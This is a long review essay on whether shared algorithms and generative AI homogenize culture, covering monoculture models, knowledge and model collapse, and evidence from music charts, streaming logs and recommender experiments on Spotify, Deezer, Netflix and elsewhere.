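Suppose five record labels each employ a scout, and each scout wrongly turns down 30% of good demos. If their mistakes are independent, all five turn down about one good demo in 400. Now suppose the labels replace their scouts with the same scoring program, which wrongly turns down only 20%. The program is more accurate than any of the scouts, but all five labels now turn down the same one in five good demos.

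*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) reviews such models and reports that the decision-makers are often worse off, because the system as a whole contains less information. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines the effect on applicants, who may be rejected wherever they apply.

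Not every model of monoculture predicts serious losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss of total welfare is limited in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. But total welfare can stay high even when the same few people lose out every time, and a culture could lose whole styles in the same way.

Researchers can test for the effect by counting how often every label, or every festival or publisher, rejects the same work, and comparing this with the rate before they shared a tool. The earlier rate is a better baseline than the rate expected if each made decisions independently, because human scouts also share tastes.

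### Competition among people who use the same generator

Two people who use the same chatbot can word their requests differently, so it is less obvious why they would produce the same thing. Raghavan's model assumes that rewording a request can change how often a tool gives each answer, but not how it ranks them. Each type of answer has a value, and a producer earns less of that value when more rivals make the same type.

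Suppose two writers can each write a detective story worth 3 or a ghost story worth 2, and that they split the value if they choose the same type. A writer with no rival would always write the detective story. If both writers do, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to the ghost story. In equilibrium, each writes the detective story with probability 0.8. Readers would be best served if that probability were 0.6, because both types would then be more likely to get written. The effective number of types is 1 without competition, 1.65 in equilibrium, and 1.96 at the best mix for readers.

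Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. Output becomes more diverse when there are more rivals or a heavier penalty for duplication, but never more diverse than is best for society. He concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets.

There are two reasons to be less confident. First, the theorems compare AI users under strong competition with AI users under weak competition, so they don't show that strong competition makes writing as varied as it was before AI. Second, if the tool ranks a worthless idea above a good one, writers can produce the good one only if they produce the worthless one at least as often. Switching to another tool helps only if that tool ranks ideas differently.

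The model also applies only where people do worse by resembling others. People don't lose money when their office emails sound alike, for example. Even in creative work, people can be rewarded in the short term for producing similar things. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that taking ideas from AI raised the ratings of people's metaphors but made the whole pool less varied.

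To test Raghavan's prediction, researchers would first need to check whether a work earns less when there are more close copies of it. Where it does, AI-assisted work should become more varied as more rivals adopt the same tools. If it became more alike instead, the prediction would fail.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens when AI makes common knowledge cheaper to get than rare knowledge. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for a sample from an AI, or do nothing. The AI's samples all fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40% of the curve. The model treats public knowledge as an estimate built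 from the latest 100 samples.

In the simulation, people earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more rewarding as others neglect them. The simulation tests whether this incentive is enough to prevent a collapse.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When the AI costs as much as the full curve, the gap is 0.09. It rises to 0.22 when the AI is 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when it is 50% cheaper. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

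In this model, the damage depends on the assumptions. It is small if the AI cuts off only what lies beyond two standard deviations, and it shrinks if people quickly learn which source is more valuable. Most importantly, the narrowing gets worse over time only if each new generation takes the knowledge it inherits to be the full range and searches within it. Otherwise, cheap AI thins the tails of the distribution, but the distribution stays stable and does not collapse.

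That suggests measuring whether newcomers to a field know a narrower range of work than their predecessors did at the same stage. Peterson's model also suggests that people will use archives and rarely cited sources less as AI gets cheaper. If use of these sources held steady because rare finds had become more valuable, people would be correcting the problem themselves.

Counting AI-written texts would not be an adequate test of homogenization. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks a chatbot for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them by hand. The substance comes from the model, but AI-writing detectors would not flag it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that the few models that distribute knowledge at scale also influence which topics the public considers important.

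In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a different mechanism with a similar outcome. In their model, a person who works out a problem also adds a little to shared knowledge. AI agents that give good personal advice make this work less worthwhile, so shared knowledge stops growing. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort readily enough, shared knowledge eventually vanishes. MIT's summary of the model describes a critical threshold below which the loss of knowledge weakens the incentive to learn, which in turn reduces knowledge further.

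This model describes how much a society knows, so it bears on variety only indirectly. It also depends on how strongly people reduce their effort when AI improves, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original paper did not measure this. Experimenters could measure it directly by giving people advice of varying accuracy and recording how much they still work out for themselves. If people hardly cut back, the collapse would not follow. The critique also objects to the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is getting harder to defend.

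### Model collapse and the case for keeping human data

Even if people's habits stay the same, AI models can lose rare material when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this degradation in 2023.

Suppose a collection of 100 songs contains 90 pop songs and ten songs that each belong to a different rare genre. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new songs. Each rare genre has a 37% chance of being absent from the new songs, so on average about six of the ten remain. Each later model trains only on the 100 songs written by the previous one. On average, about five rare genres are left after two rounds and fewer than two after ten. A genre that has disappeared can't return, because later models have no examples of it.

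The model in this example is not biased towards pop, and pop's expected share stays at 90%, so someone who tracked only the share of hits could miss the loss entirely. Real models also introduce errors. Peterson reproduces an example from Shumailov and colleagues in which a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

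Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that such experiments discard the human data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. They found that if synthetic data is added to the human data instead, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

In the song example, suppose developers train each model on the 100 original songs plus the latest 100 machine-made ones. A genre that drops out of the machine-made songs still makes up half a percent of the training data, and it has a 39% chance of reappearing in the next batch. But Peterson cites work in which small amounts of synthetic data damaged an image model, which then recovered poorly even after training on real images.

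An archive of human work also protects only what people have already made. If new human writing increasingly repeats what chatbots told its writers, as in the film example, it will add little that is new to the training data. The model-collapse hypothesis predicts that rare genres, words and facts will become rarer in the output of each new model as the share of synthetic training data rises. Stable coverage of rare material, measured against a fixed human archive, would support the reply.

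### Why culture might resist

Cheaper production could add variety to what gets made. If a song costs €1,000 to make and its niche audience will pay €400 in total, nobody makes it for the money. If AI cuts the cost to €100, the song becomes worth making. This long-tail argument, applied to creators, predicts more small-audience works by first-time creators. The argument would fail if newcomers' works clustered around the same styles as everyone else's. Dong and Yakura's experiment gives some reason for concern. Non-native English writers produced a more varied pool of metaphors than native writers when they worked without AI, but the difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

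The desire to be distinctive may help too, and Liu reports that it is especially strong in people who worry that others will mistake their writing for AI. But avoiding AI-sounding words doesn't guarantee variety. If a million writers drop the same ten words, they become more alike in that respect, and the next models will learn from what they write instead. To see whether avoidance helps, we would need to measure whether writers who drop an AI-sounding phrase replace it with many different phrases or all choose the same one.

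If Acerbi is right that new cultures keep forming at small scale, new local styles should appear at least as fast as old ones disappear, and some should last. He could be right even if overall similarity scores don't fall, so researchers would have to test this by counting the styles that appear and disappear within communities.

Rogers' paradox, from the theory of cultural evolution, is also a warning about copying. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so copiers do well while they are rare. As they multiply, fewer people check whether the copied knowledge still works, and in the end copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), when Collins and colleagues (2026) added an AI that tracks the population's average, the paradox remained unless people could learn for themselves after the AI's answer had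 failed.

It is less clear what would count as failure in art. A cook whose recipe doesn't work goes back to experimenting, but a stale metaphor never fails in this way. Boredom would have to prompt the search for something new, and that may also depend on the software. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave their simulated customers a strong appetite for variety, the recommender that gives less weight to hits lowered the Gini coefficient of sales by 0.03 instead of raising it by 0.02. The basic recommender still concentrated sales, because it offered little to people who were tired of hits.

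## Musical diversity in charts and listening records

Old recordings and charts provide a baseline for judging how recommender systems have affected music. Popular music was already becoming more uniform in some respects and more varied in others decades before algorithms chose much of what people heard.

### Popular music before streaming

*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010, in genres from rock to electronic. The researchers described each beat by its pitches, loudness and timbre (the quality that makes a guitar sound different from a piano), then grouped the beats into a set of distinct sounds. For each year, they drew ten samples of a million beats each from a five-year window around it and counted how often each sound occurred.

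The common combinations of notes hardly changed, and their rankings for any two years had a correlation above 0.91. But musicians increasingly followed a few conventional paths from one combination to the next. Timbre also became less varied from 1965 on, as common timbres became more common and rare ones became rarer. The median loudness of recordings rose by 9 decibels, although the spread between quieter and louder beats stayed at about 9.5 decibels.

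Different timbres became common over time, however, and Serrà and colleagues suggest this could have hidden the trend from listeners. Someone who heard synthesizers replace guitars would have noticed something new, even if fewer sounds dominated than before.

Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Popular Music*, studied only hits, using 30-second clips of 17,094 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. Software described each song as a mixture of 16 "topics", eight based on chord changes and eight on timbre, and the researchers grouped the songs into 13 styles. Their four measures of diversity were the number of songs in the charts each year, the effective numbers of styles and topics, and the spread of the songs around the year's average.

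The effective number of topics and the spread both fell to a low around 1984, then recovered and peaked in the early 2000s. Variety in timbre fell because aggressive drums and loud guitars had taken over the charts, and it recovered when rap later displaced some of that music. Comparing the 1960s with 1984 would therefore show homogenization, while comparing 1984 with 2002 would show the opposite. Mauch and colleagues found no evidence that the charts became steadily more uniform over the whole period.

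The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they sampled different music. Serrà and colleagues used the Million Song Dataset, a research collection that is not limited to hits. Rap could easily have added variety to the charts while the most common sounds in recorded music as a whole became more common. The collection may also represent early decades poorly, since an obscure record from 1958 had to survive and be digitized to get into it.

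The studies also measured different things. Serrà and colleagues pooled beats across songs, while Mauch and colleagues measured the spread between songs. Suppose ten songs each use a single timbre, a different one for each song, and another ten songs each use all ten timbres equally. The two sets would look identical if we pooled their beats, but the spread between songs would be larger in the first set, where no two songs share a timbre.

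*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) also used the Million Song Dataset, but compared Hot 100 songs with random samples of other recordings. It found that hits were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than 50 years earlier, but had become more alike in loudness. Hits also clustered more tightly around an average level of complexity than other recordings did. Timbre became more complex in recordings overall but not in hits, so trends in the charts don't necessarily hold for everything musicians make.

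Songwriters can also converge on a style without software. In the Eurovision Song Contest, where European countries compete with one song each, the entries have become steadily more pop since the contest began, according to *Breaking the Code* (2025). Pop became common among the winners first, levelling off at about half of them by 1970, which suggests that countries were copying what did well.

### Charts in the streaming era

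*Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* looks at weekly charts in ten countries from 1990 to 2015 and divides the digital years into periods named after Napster, iTunes, YouTube and Spotify. The hits became less varied in sound during the iTunes and YouTube periods, then significantly more varied once audio streaming began. If streaming had made hits more uniform, we would expect the opposite. But this evidence rests on timing, and other things changed in the same years. For example, if a chart starts to count streams as well as sales, it also starts to record the choices of a different group of people.

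Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, used Spotify data from 39 countries over four years and found that countries' charts were also becoming more distinct from one another. More songs, artists and record labels were reaching the top charts than a few years earlier. The change started at the top of the charts, where diversity rose faster than lower down. Streaming was already well established during the period they studied.

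Their finding concerns differences between countries, and a country's own chart could still have become less varied. Suppose two countries start with identical charts of ten songs. Later the charts share only four songs, so together they contain sixteen different songs instead of ten. The charts now differ more from each other, but if the six local songs on each are all in the same style, each chart may well sound more uniform than before.

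Journalists at *The Economist* found a similar shift in language when they classified the top 100 Spotify tracks in 70 countries from 2017 to 2021, according to MultiLingual's *The Economist shares data on English's role in global pop culture*. English-language music remained popular but was losing ground to songs in local languages.

Both results could partly reflect changes in who uses Spotify. Suppose foreign songs make up 70% of plays among a country's early users but only 30% among people who join later. Once the later group accounts for half of all plays, the foreign share has fallen from 70% to 50% without anyone's taste changing. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same listeners over time, which they can't do with charts.

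Local industries may also matter more than the technology. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *The Sound of Diversity* says that algorithms and playlists could favour British and American music and global superstars, but that countries with strong live music, domestic labels and access to funding tend to withstand that pressure better. If so, two countries with the same recommender could have different charts, one more local and the other more global.

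Charts are also limited because they rank a fixed number of songs and don't show how much of all listening each song accounts for. A top 200 could become more varied while those 200 songs took a growing share of all plays. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) points out that charts are not neutral records, because they also shape the commercial music they track.

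### When people start to stream

In a 2018 study in *Marketing Science*, Hannes Datta, George Knox and Bart Bronnenberg used listening logs to follow a panel of individual listeners on many platforms. According to Anderson and colleagues, Datta and his coauthors found that adopting streaming increased both the amount and the diversity of the music people listened to.

This is good news for individual listeners, but we can't attribute it to recommendations. A subscriber can try another album at no extra cost, which could broaden their listening even on a service that only offered search. People who listen more will also tend to hear more artists, even if they choose music the same way as before.

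Listeners who each broaden their taste can also become more alike, as Ana and Ben did when they discovered each other's music. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025) describes a 2014 study of iTunes listeners in which Kartik Hosanagar and colleagues found that personalised recommendations introduced people to new artists and also increased the overlap between different people's listening. The increased overlap is some evidence against the fear that recommendations trap people in separate bubbles, but it also means that listeners became less different from one another.

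### Organic and programmed listening on Spotify

The largest study of listening logs comes from Spotify. Anderson and colleagues analysed the listening of more than 100 million paying subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. They used a measure of diversity called the GS-score to compare each person's organic and programmed listening. Programmed listening was less diverse for the vast majority of subscribers.

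They call this an association, and it could easily arise without recommendations narrowing anyone's taste. Someone might use a techno playlist for running and search for all sorts of music at the weekend. Their programmed listening would be narrow because they want steady music when they run. Without the playlist, they might play the same techno album every time, which would be narrower still.

Programmed listening includes charts and playlists curated by people, while organic listening includes algorithmically ranked search results and other users' playlists. The gap between the two is therefore not a comparison of algorithms with human choice.

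Part of the gap could also come from the GS-score itself, which tends to be higher, indicating narrower taste, when someone has played only a few songs. If every pair of songs in a collection has a similarity of 0.25, a listener who plays 100 of them once each scores 0.51, while one who plays only five scores 0.63. People who do little programmed listening could therefore appear to have narrower programmed taste than they do. Anderson and colleagues adjust for activity in other parts of their analysis but describe no such adjustment here. The average subscriber played about 700 songs that month, so this effect is unlikely to explain the gap for people who often used both kinds of listening.

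People aged 45 and over had less diverse organic listening than those aged 18 to 24, but more diverse programmed listening. A recommender that narrowed everyone's listening by the same amount wouldn't produce this reversal, so it must depend partly on the listeners or how they use the service.

Anderson and colleagues then compared listeners' scores in July 2018 and July 2019. They report that people whose listening became more diverse did so by shifting from programmed to organic listening, especially to playlists in their own libraries. Measuring changes in diversity is more informative than taking a snapshot. But the chart behind the claim compares where the two groups' plays came from in July 2019, after the change. People whose listening broadened may already have used fewer recommendations the year before. Even if they did cut back, a growing interest in music could have caused both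 changes.

Diversity was also strongly associated with loyalty to Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening were 25 percentage points more likely to have left a year later than those with the broadest. The gap was about 10 points among highly active subscribers. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the broadest listening were 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers than those with the narrowest.

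If broad listening caused people to stay on Spotify, the company would have a commercial reason to encourage it. But Anderson and colleagues note that broad listening and staying could both be signs of an engaged music lover. In that case, recommending unfamiliar songs to people with narrow taste wouldn't keep them, and it might drive some away.

Their study did include a randomized test, with 540,000 free users and seven playlists that each covered a decade of music. For one week, the order of the songs depended on their popularity, their similarity to the user's past listening, or a trained model's prediction. People with narrow taste played 26% more songs when the order was based on similarity rather than popularity, and those with broad taste played 10% more. The researchers measured plays and skips, not how diverse anyone's listening became, so we can't conclude from the test whether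 recommendations reduce diversity.

### Editors and algorithms on Deezer

Playlists chosen by people can have quite different effects from playlists chosen by algorithms. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) separated the two on Deezer, a French streaming service, using a year of listening by 8,639 randomly chosen subscribers in France, about 51 million plays. They sorted artists by popularity into four groups with equal numbers of plays and checked how people had reached the songs.

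| Artists, by popularity | Algorithmic | Editorial | Organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 73 | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| Next 319 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Next 1,462 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| All others (more than 160,000) | 15% | 5% | 80% |

Algorithms accounted for a smaller share of plays for the biggest stars than for any other group of artists, while editors' playlists favoured popular artists. This held broadly across types of user, including people who normally chose their own music. Spotify's "programmed" category combines algorithmic recommendations with editors' playlists, so its average could hide these opposite tendencies.

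Villermet and colleagues also measured repetition, by dividing the number of different songs by the number of plays. The most repetitive listeners were those who chose nearly all their own music. This is compatible with the Spotify result, because someone can repeat a few songs that are very different from each other. For example, someone's organic listening might consist of five unrelated songs played 20 times each, and their programmed listening of 100 techno tracks played once each, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two. The programmed listening is far less repetitive but much narrower, with a GS-score of 0.90 compared with 0.45 for the organic listening.

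Another study of Deezer found the opposite of Spotify's result, even though it also measured how similar songs were. Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, followed 2,701 people for about two years. The average distance between the songs a person played was 0.30 for those who relied most on algorithms and 0.28 for those who chose nearly everything themselves. The difference is small, and it compares groups of people rather than two kinds of listening by the same person. Some of the disagreement could also come from the embeddings, since Deezer's is based on sound and Spotify's on playlists.

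Their more important finding is that organic listening is a poor baseline. If Deezer's algorithm introduces someone to a song on Monday and they save it and play it 40 times, the log shows one algorithmic play and 40 organic ones. When Shakespeare and Roth traced such songs back to where each person first played them, every group depended more on recommendations than its raw figures showed. The shift was largest for people who already used recommendations most. If a recommender made someone's library more or less varied, their organic listening would therefore change too, and a comparison against that baseline would not attribute the change to the recommender.

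Villermet and colleagues used radio as a baseline for listening on Deezer. They collected a year of broadcasts from 39 French stations and compared repetition at each hour of the day. Most stations played fewer than ten different songs per 100 plays, while the averages for the groups of Deezer users ranged from 28 to 41. Some of this gap is an artefact, because a station plays many more songs in a year than a person does and the ratio falls as plays add up. Even so, two public stations, FIP and France Musique, had more varied schedules than any of the user groups. The artists people heard on Deezer were close to the middle of the stations' range in popularity.

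These figures give some support to Fleder and Hosanagar's point, drawn from a simulation, that a recommender's effect depends on what it replaces. A listener who switches from a hit station to Deezer's recommendations will probably hear more distinct songs, while one who switches from FIP may well hear fewer.

### Which songs labels release

Recommendations could also change which songs record labels release. Schnidman, an economist at Microsoft, tests this with a model of the music business based on Spotify listening sessions from 2018. In the model, a label receives a finished song and releases it if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. Spotify's algorithm then recommends the song with some probability, and listeners play it, skip it or stop listening. After fitting the model to the data, Schnidman calculates which releases would still make money if the algorithm recommended songs differently.

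With random recommendations, 274 of 1,053 successful songs from 2018 would have become unprofitable. Listeners would have been about 4% worse off, because they would have had fewer songs and a harder time finding ones they liked. With recommendations based only on popularity, like the best-seller lists in the old iTunes store, just 291 songs would have been profitable and listeners would have been 13% worse off. On this evidence, personalised recommendations support many more releases than either alternative.

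Schnidman also concludes that recommendations have made songs shorter and more alike. He reports that songs would be 33 seconds longer on average if recommendations were random, but the 33 seconds is the difference between the songs that would survive (217 seconds) and those that would disappear (184 seconds). All 1,053 songs average about 208 seconds, so the average would rise by only about 9 seconds.

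The evidence that song lengths became more alike is weaker still. Schnidman gives the standard deviations of length in the two groups as 1.75 and 2.61 seconds, but his text and table assign them to opposite groups. These figures are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, because the standard deviation for songs in Spotify's top 200 is 54 seconds. If the table is right and the figures are standard errors, the standard deviation of song length would be roughly 49 or 50 seconds with either kind of recommendation. The model would then show that personalised recommendations shorten songs slightly and increase their number, without making their lengths more alike.

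The results depend on strong assumptions. Schnidman had no data on what songs cost to make, so he inferred the costs from expected revenue and the labels' usual profit margins. As a result, losing between a fifth and a quarter of its revenue would typically make a song unprofitable. The songs also all reached Spotify's top 200, so the model offers little evidence about niche music. And because labels in the model can only accept or reject a finished song, it leaves out songwriters who write shorter songs to suit the algorithm.

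Such songwriters may exist. Schnidman finds that hits on the Hot 100 became about 40 seconds shorter as streaming and then Spotify's recommendations arrived, while listeners' taste for song length barely changed. But Spotify pays for a play once it has lasted 30 seconds, however long the song is, so labels would have a reason to shorten songs even if nobody used recommendations. In the same analysis, songs had already become about 20 seconds shorter when paid downloads arrived, before Spotify operated in the US.

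### The missing world without algorithms

To know whether recommendations made listening more uniform, we would need to know what the same people would have heard without them. Larger datasets don't solve this problem. With 100 million listeners, Spotify can measure the gap between organic and programmed listening very precisely, but the listeners and occasions still differ between the two. Researchers can adjust for differences that the service records, such as age or activity, but it rarely records why someone played a song.

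Following the same people over time controls for lasting differences between them, but not for changes in the music available. If a service adds a million songs from West Africa and its users' listening becomes more varied, the cause may be the new songs rather than the recommender. Similarly, a fan may listen more narrowly for a while because their favourite genre has had an unusually good year for new music. Song generators such as Suno and Udio complicate this further. Schnidman suggests that they could speed up homogenization by producing music designed for the algorithm, or add variety by making songs cheaper to produce.

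Recommendations also affect people who never use them. If an algorithm makes a song popular, those people may hear it on the radio or from a friend, then search for it themselves. Their listening becomes more like everyone else's, but the streaming service records these plays as organic. Comparing them with people who use recommendations would then understate how much the algorithm had made listening more alike. Randomly assigning recommendations wouldn't fully solve this, because people without them would still hear the songs the algorithm had made popular.

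## Experiments that changed what people were recommended

An experiment can provide the comparison that listening records lack. If a service randomly assigns recommendations to listeners, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including their taste and reasons for listening. Any later difference in what they play, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the recommendations.

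### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much people's choice of music depends on what others have chosen. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it.

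Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds all began with the same songs, similar people and download counts of zero, so they worked like eight runs of the same history.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid, so the download counts alone must have caused the extra inequality. The second version listed the most downloaded songs first, and inequality was higher still. Success also became harder to predict. The best songs, judged by their downloads among independent participants, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

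So downloads in each world were concentrated on fewer songs, but not the same ones in every world. Suppose two worlds have the same five songs, and in each world one song gets 60% of downloads and the other four get 10% each. The effective number of songs across both worlds is 3.4 if they share the same hit, but 4.2 if their hits differ. A single global chart could therefore reduce overall diversity more than separate national charts, even if every chart were equally top-heavy.

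In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants saw download counts that the researchers had inverted, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The Music Lab measured the effect of a popularity list, not of personalised recommendations. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and critics add to it and people can talk to each other.

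### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues analysed a two-week experiment, run in April and May 2019, on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None of these users had ever played a podcast on the service. Near the top of the app's home page, they all saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try". For the control group, it held the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, it held ten podcasts that a neural network had picked for each person, based mainly on their music listening.

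Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.90%. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. About 6.5% of the treatment group streamed at least one, compared with 4.8% of the control group.

Among people who streamed a podcast, average entropy over thirteen categories was 11.51% lower with personalisation. The change is small in absolute terms, equivalent to a fall from about 1.86 equally common categories to 1.73.

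The 11.51% figure is not strictly a causal effect, because personalisation also changed who streamed. If the extra people it attracted each played only one comedy show, their zero entropy would lower the average among streamers in the treatment group even if nobody's listening had become narrower. Across everyone in the experiment, entropy rose by 21.16%, mostly because more people tried podcasts.

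Holtz and colleagues tried to solve this by estimating the effect on "always takers", people who would have streamed a podcast with either kind of recommendation. They estimated a fall in entropy of 0.070, almost the same as the raw difference of 0.071. But they could not observe which people in the treatment group were always takers, so they predicted it from age, gender and account age. The method assumes that always takers and newcomers, who streamed only because of the personalised recommendations, have similar listening habits on average if they match on those three characteristics. If they do not, the estimate has much the same problem as the raw comparison. The always takers also streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalisation, which would tend to lower their entropy anyway.

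The best-known figure for diversity across users is a rise of 5.96%. The paper's abstract calls this "aggregate diversity", but the researchers calculated it from how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, so it measures how much listeners differ from one another. The published value for the treatment group, 0.753, is higher than the printed formula allows with thirteen categories, so the formula probably contains a misprint. Their evidence on pooled diversity is in an appendix. The Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, which means personalisation spread listening more evenly among these podcasts.

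Part of the increase in differences between people follows from the experiment's design. Two Danish women in their late twenties saw the same ten podcasts if they were in the control group, but could see quite different ones if they were in the treatment group.

Personalisation also affected listening outside the home page, where podcast streams rose by 10.47% and entropy among the people who streamed there was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations can change what people seek out. Some of these streams could also have come from people using search or their library to return to a show they had first found on the shelf.

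The effects shrank quickly after the two weeks ended. However, Spotify removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the later data are a poor test of whether longer personalisation would have lasting effects.

Podcasts are an imperfect stand-in for music. Someone may follow two podcasts for years but play hundreds of songs in a month. The shelf also disappeared once a user had streamed a podcast, so the experiment mostly affected the first podcast a user chose, while a music recommender influences thousands of choices and learns from them. The categories are also broad, and 68% of podcasts had only one category.

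### A shop and a news site

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) found the opposite effect on pooled diversity. They used a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. One smaller group saw products that people who had viewed the same item had also viewed, and another saw products that people who had bought the same item had also bought.

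Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer types of product, and purchase-based recommendations had the larger effect. With them, the best-selling type of product made up 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% without any recommendations. Niche products also sold more than before, but sales of popular products grew faster. A small manufacturer could therefore benefit from a recommender that reduces diversity.

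The diversity of each person's purchases showed no clear change overall, but the test had little chance of detecting one because 98.5% of visitors bought nothing and buyers averaged about 2.5 purchases each. For films, which the researchers examined more closely, individuals bought a wider range of genres, but total sales became more concentrated because the recommendations led similar people to explore the same things.

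Personalisation on a news site narrowed what individual readers clicked. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that ran for more than 20 weeks at a major German news outlet. On each visit, the site randomly showed readers either the human editor's homepage or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article, only from the 80 or so articles the editor had already put on the page.

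When the algorithm chose, each reader's clicks on the fourth article were about 6% more concentrated in a few news categories. The algorithm had little effect at first, when it relied on what other readers were clicking, but the effect grew as it learned about the individual. This suggests that using personal history, rather than automation as such, caused the narrowing. The effect was largest for readers whose clicks were already concentrated before the experiment.

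The fourth article received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the overall mix of news anyone read probably changed very little. The researchers did not report whether readers became more or less like one another. The diversity result comes from a working paper, and the abstract of the journal version (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) does not mention it.

### Streaming experiments from 2025 and 2026

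Recommenders have improved much since those experiments. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of further improvement on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, while the other received each update as the company introduced it.

The updates made recommendations and plays less concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares (the inverse of the order-2 effective number), fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles. The most popular 5% of titles lost share to the rest of the top half, while the bottom half's share hardly changed.

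Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data a recommender has on each film. When it has too little to predict who would like a film, it tends to suggest a hit instead. A better system can learn from fewer viewings, so it can find the audience for moderately popular films. Hits gain little because the system can already predict who likes them. Obscure films still have too few viewings to learn from, and few people would like them best anyway.

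All the researchers worked for Netflix, though they report that none of the updates aimed to promote moderately popular titles. The experiment compares two versions of an advanced recommender, so it doesn't show whether having a recommender at all concentrates viewing.

Music services also run large experiments, but they often measure engagement instead of diversity. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) describes a two-week test that NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service, ran in May 2026. The main measure for songs was play duration, which rose by 1.0%. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) describes another test, in which a new system increased the hours people spent on recently released tracks by 3.05%. That increase could mean that people discovered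 many new artists, or that they all played the same new album.

*Climber-Pilot* (2026) reports that in a two-week test on NetEase Cloud Music, a new recommender increased the variety of genres and languages shown to highly active users by more than 2%. But this measures what the service offered, and listeners may have skipped the less familiar songs. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) tested ways to promote new releases on YouTube Music's home page, also for two weeks. Its authors caution that two weeks is too short to show whether people's musical repertoire grows.

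### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Compared with | Within-person diversity | Between-person difference | Pooled diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab: download counts | No counts | Not reported | Not reported | Fell |
| Spotify: personalised podcasts | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Fell among people who streamed | Rose | Rose |
| Retailer: "also bought" and "also viewed" | No recommendations | No clear change; rose for films | Not measured directly | Fell |
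| News site: personalised fourth article | Editor's choice | Fell for that article | Not reported | Not reported |
| Netflix: improved recommender | Older recommender | More titles per person | Not reported | Rose slightly |

Much of the disagreement about pooled diversity probably comes from differences in the comparison group. The experiments fit Fleder and Hosanagar's point that a recommender's effect depends on what it replaces. The retailer's recommendations concentrated sales compared with no recommendations, while Spotify's spread listening out compared with a list of popular podcasts.

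The algorithms differed as well. A shop that recommends what other customers bought can lead someone from a tent to a torch and then to a raincoat, which widens the range of what that person buys but leads many customers to the same products. A system that relies on someone's own history tends to offer more of what they already like. This could explain why individuals' choices narrowed on the news site but not in the shop.

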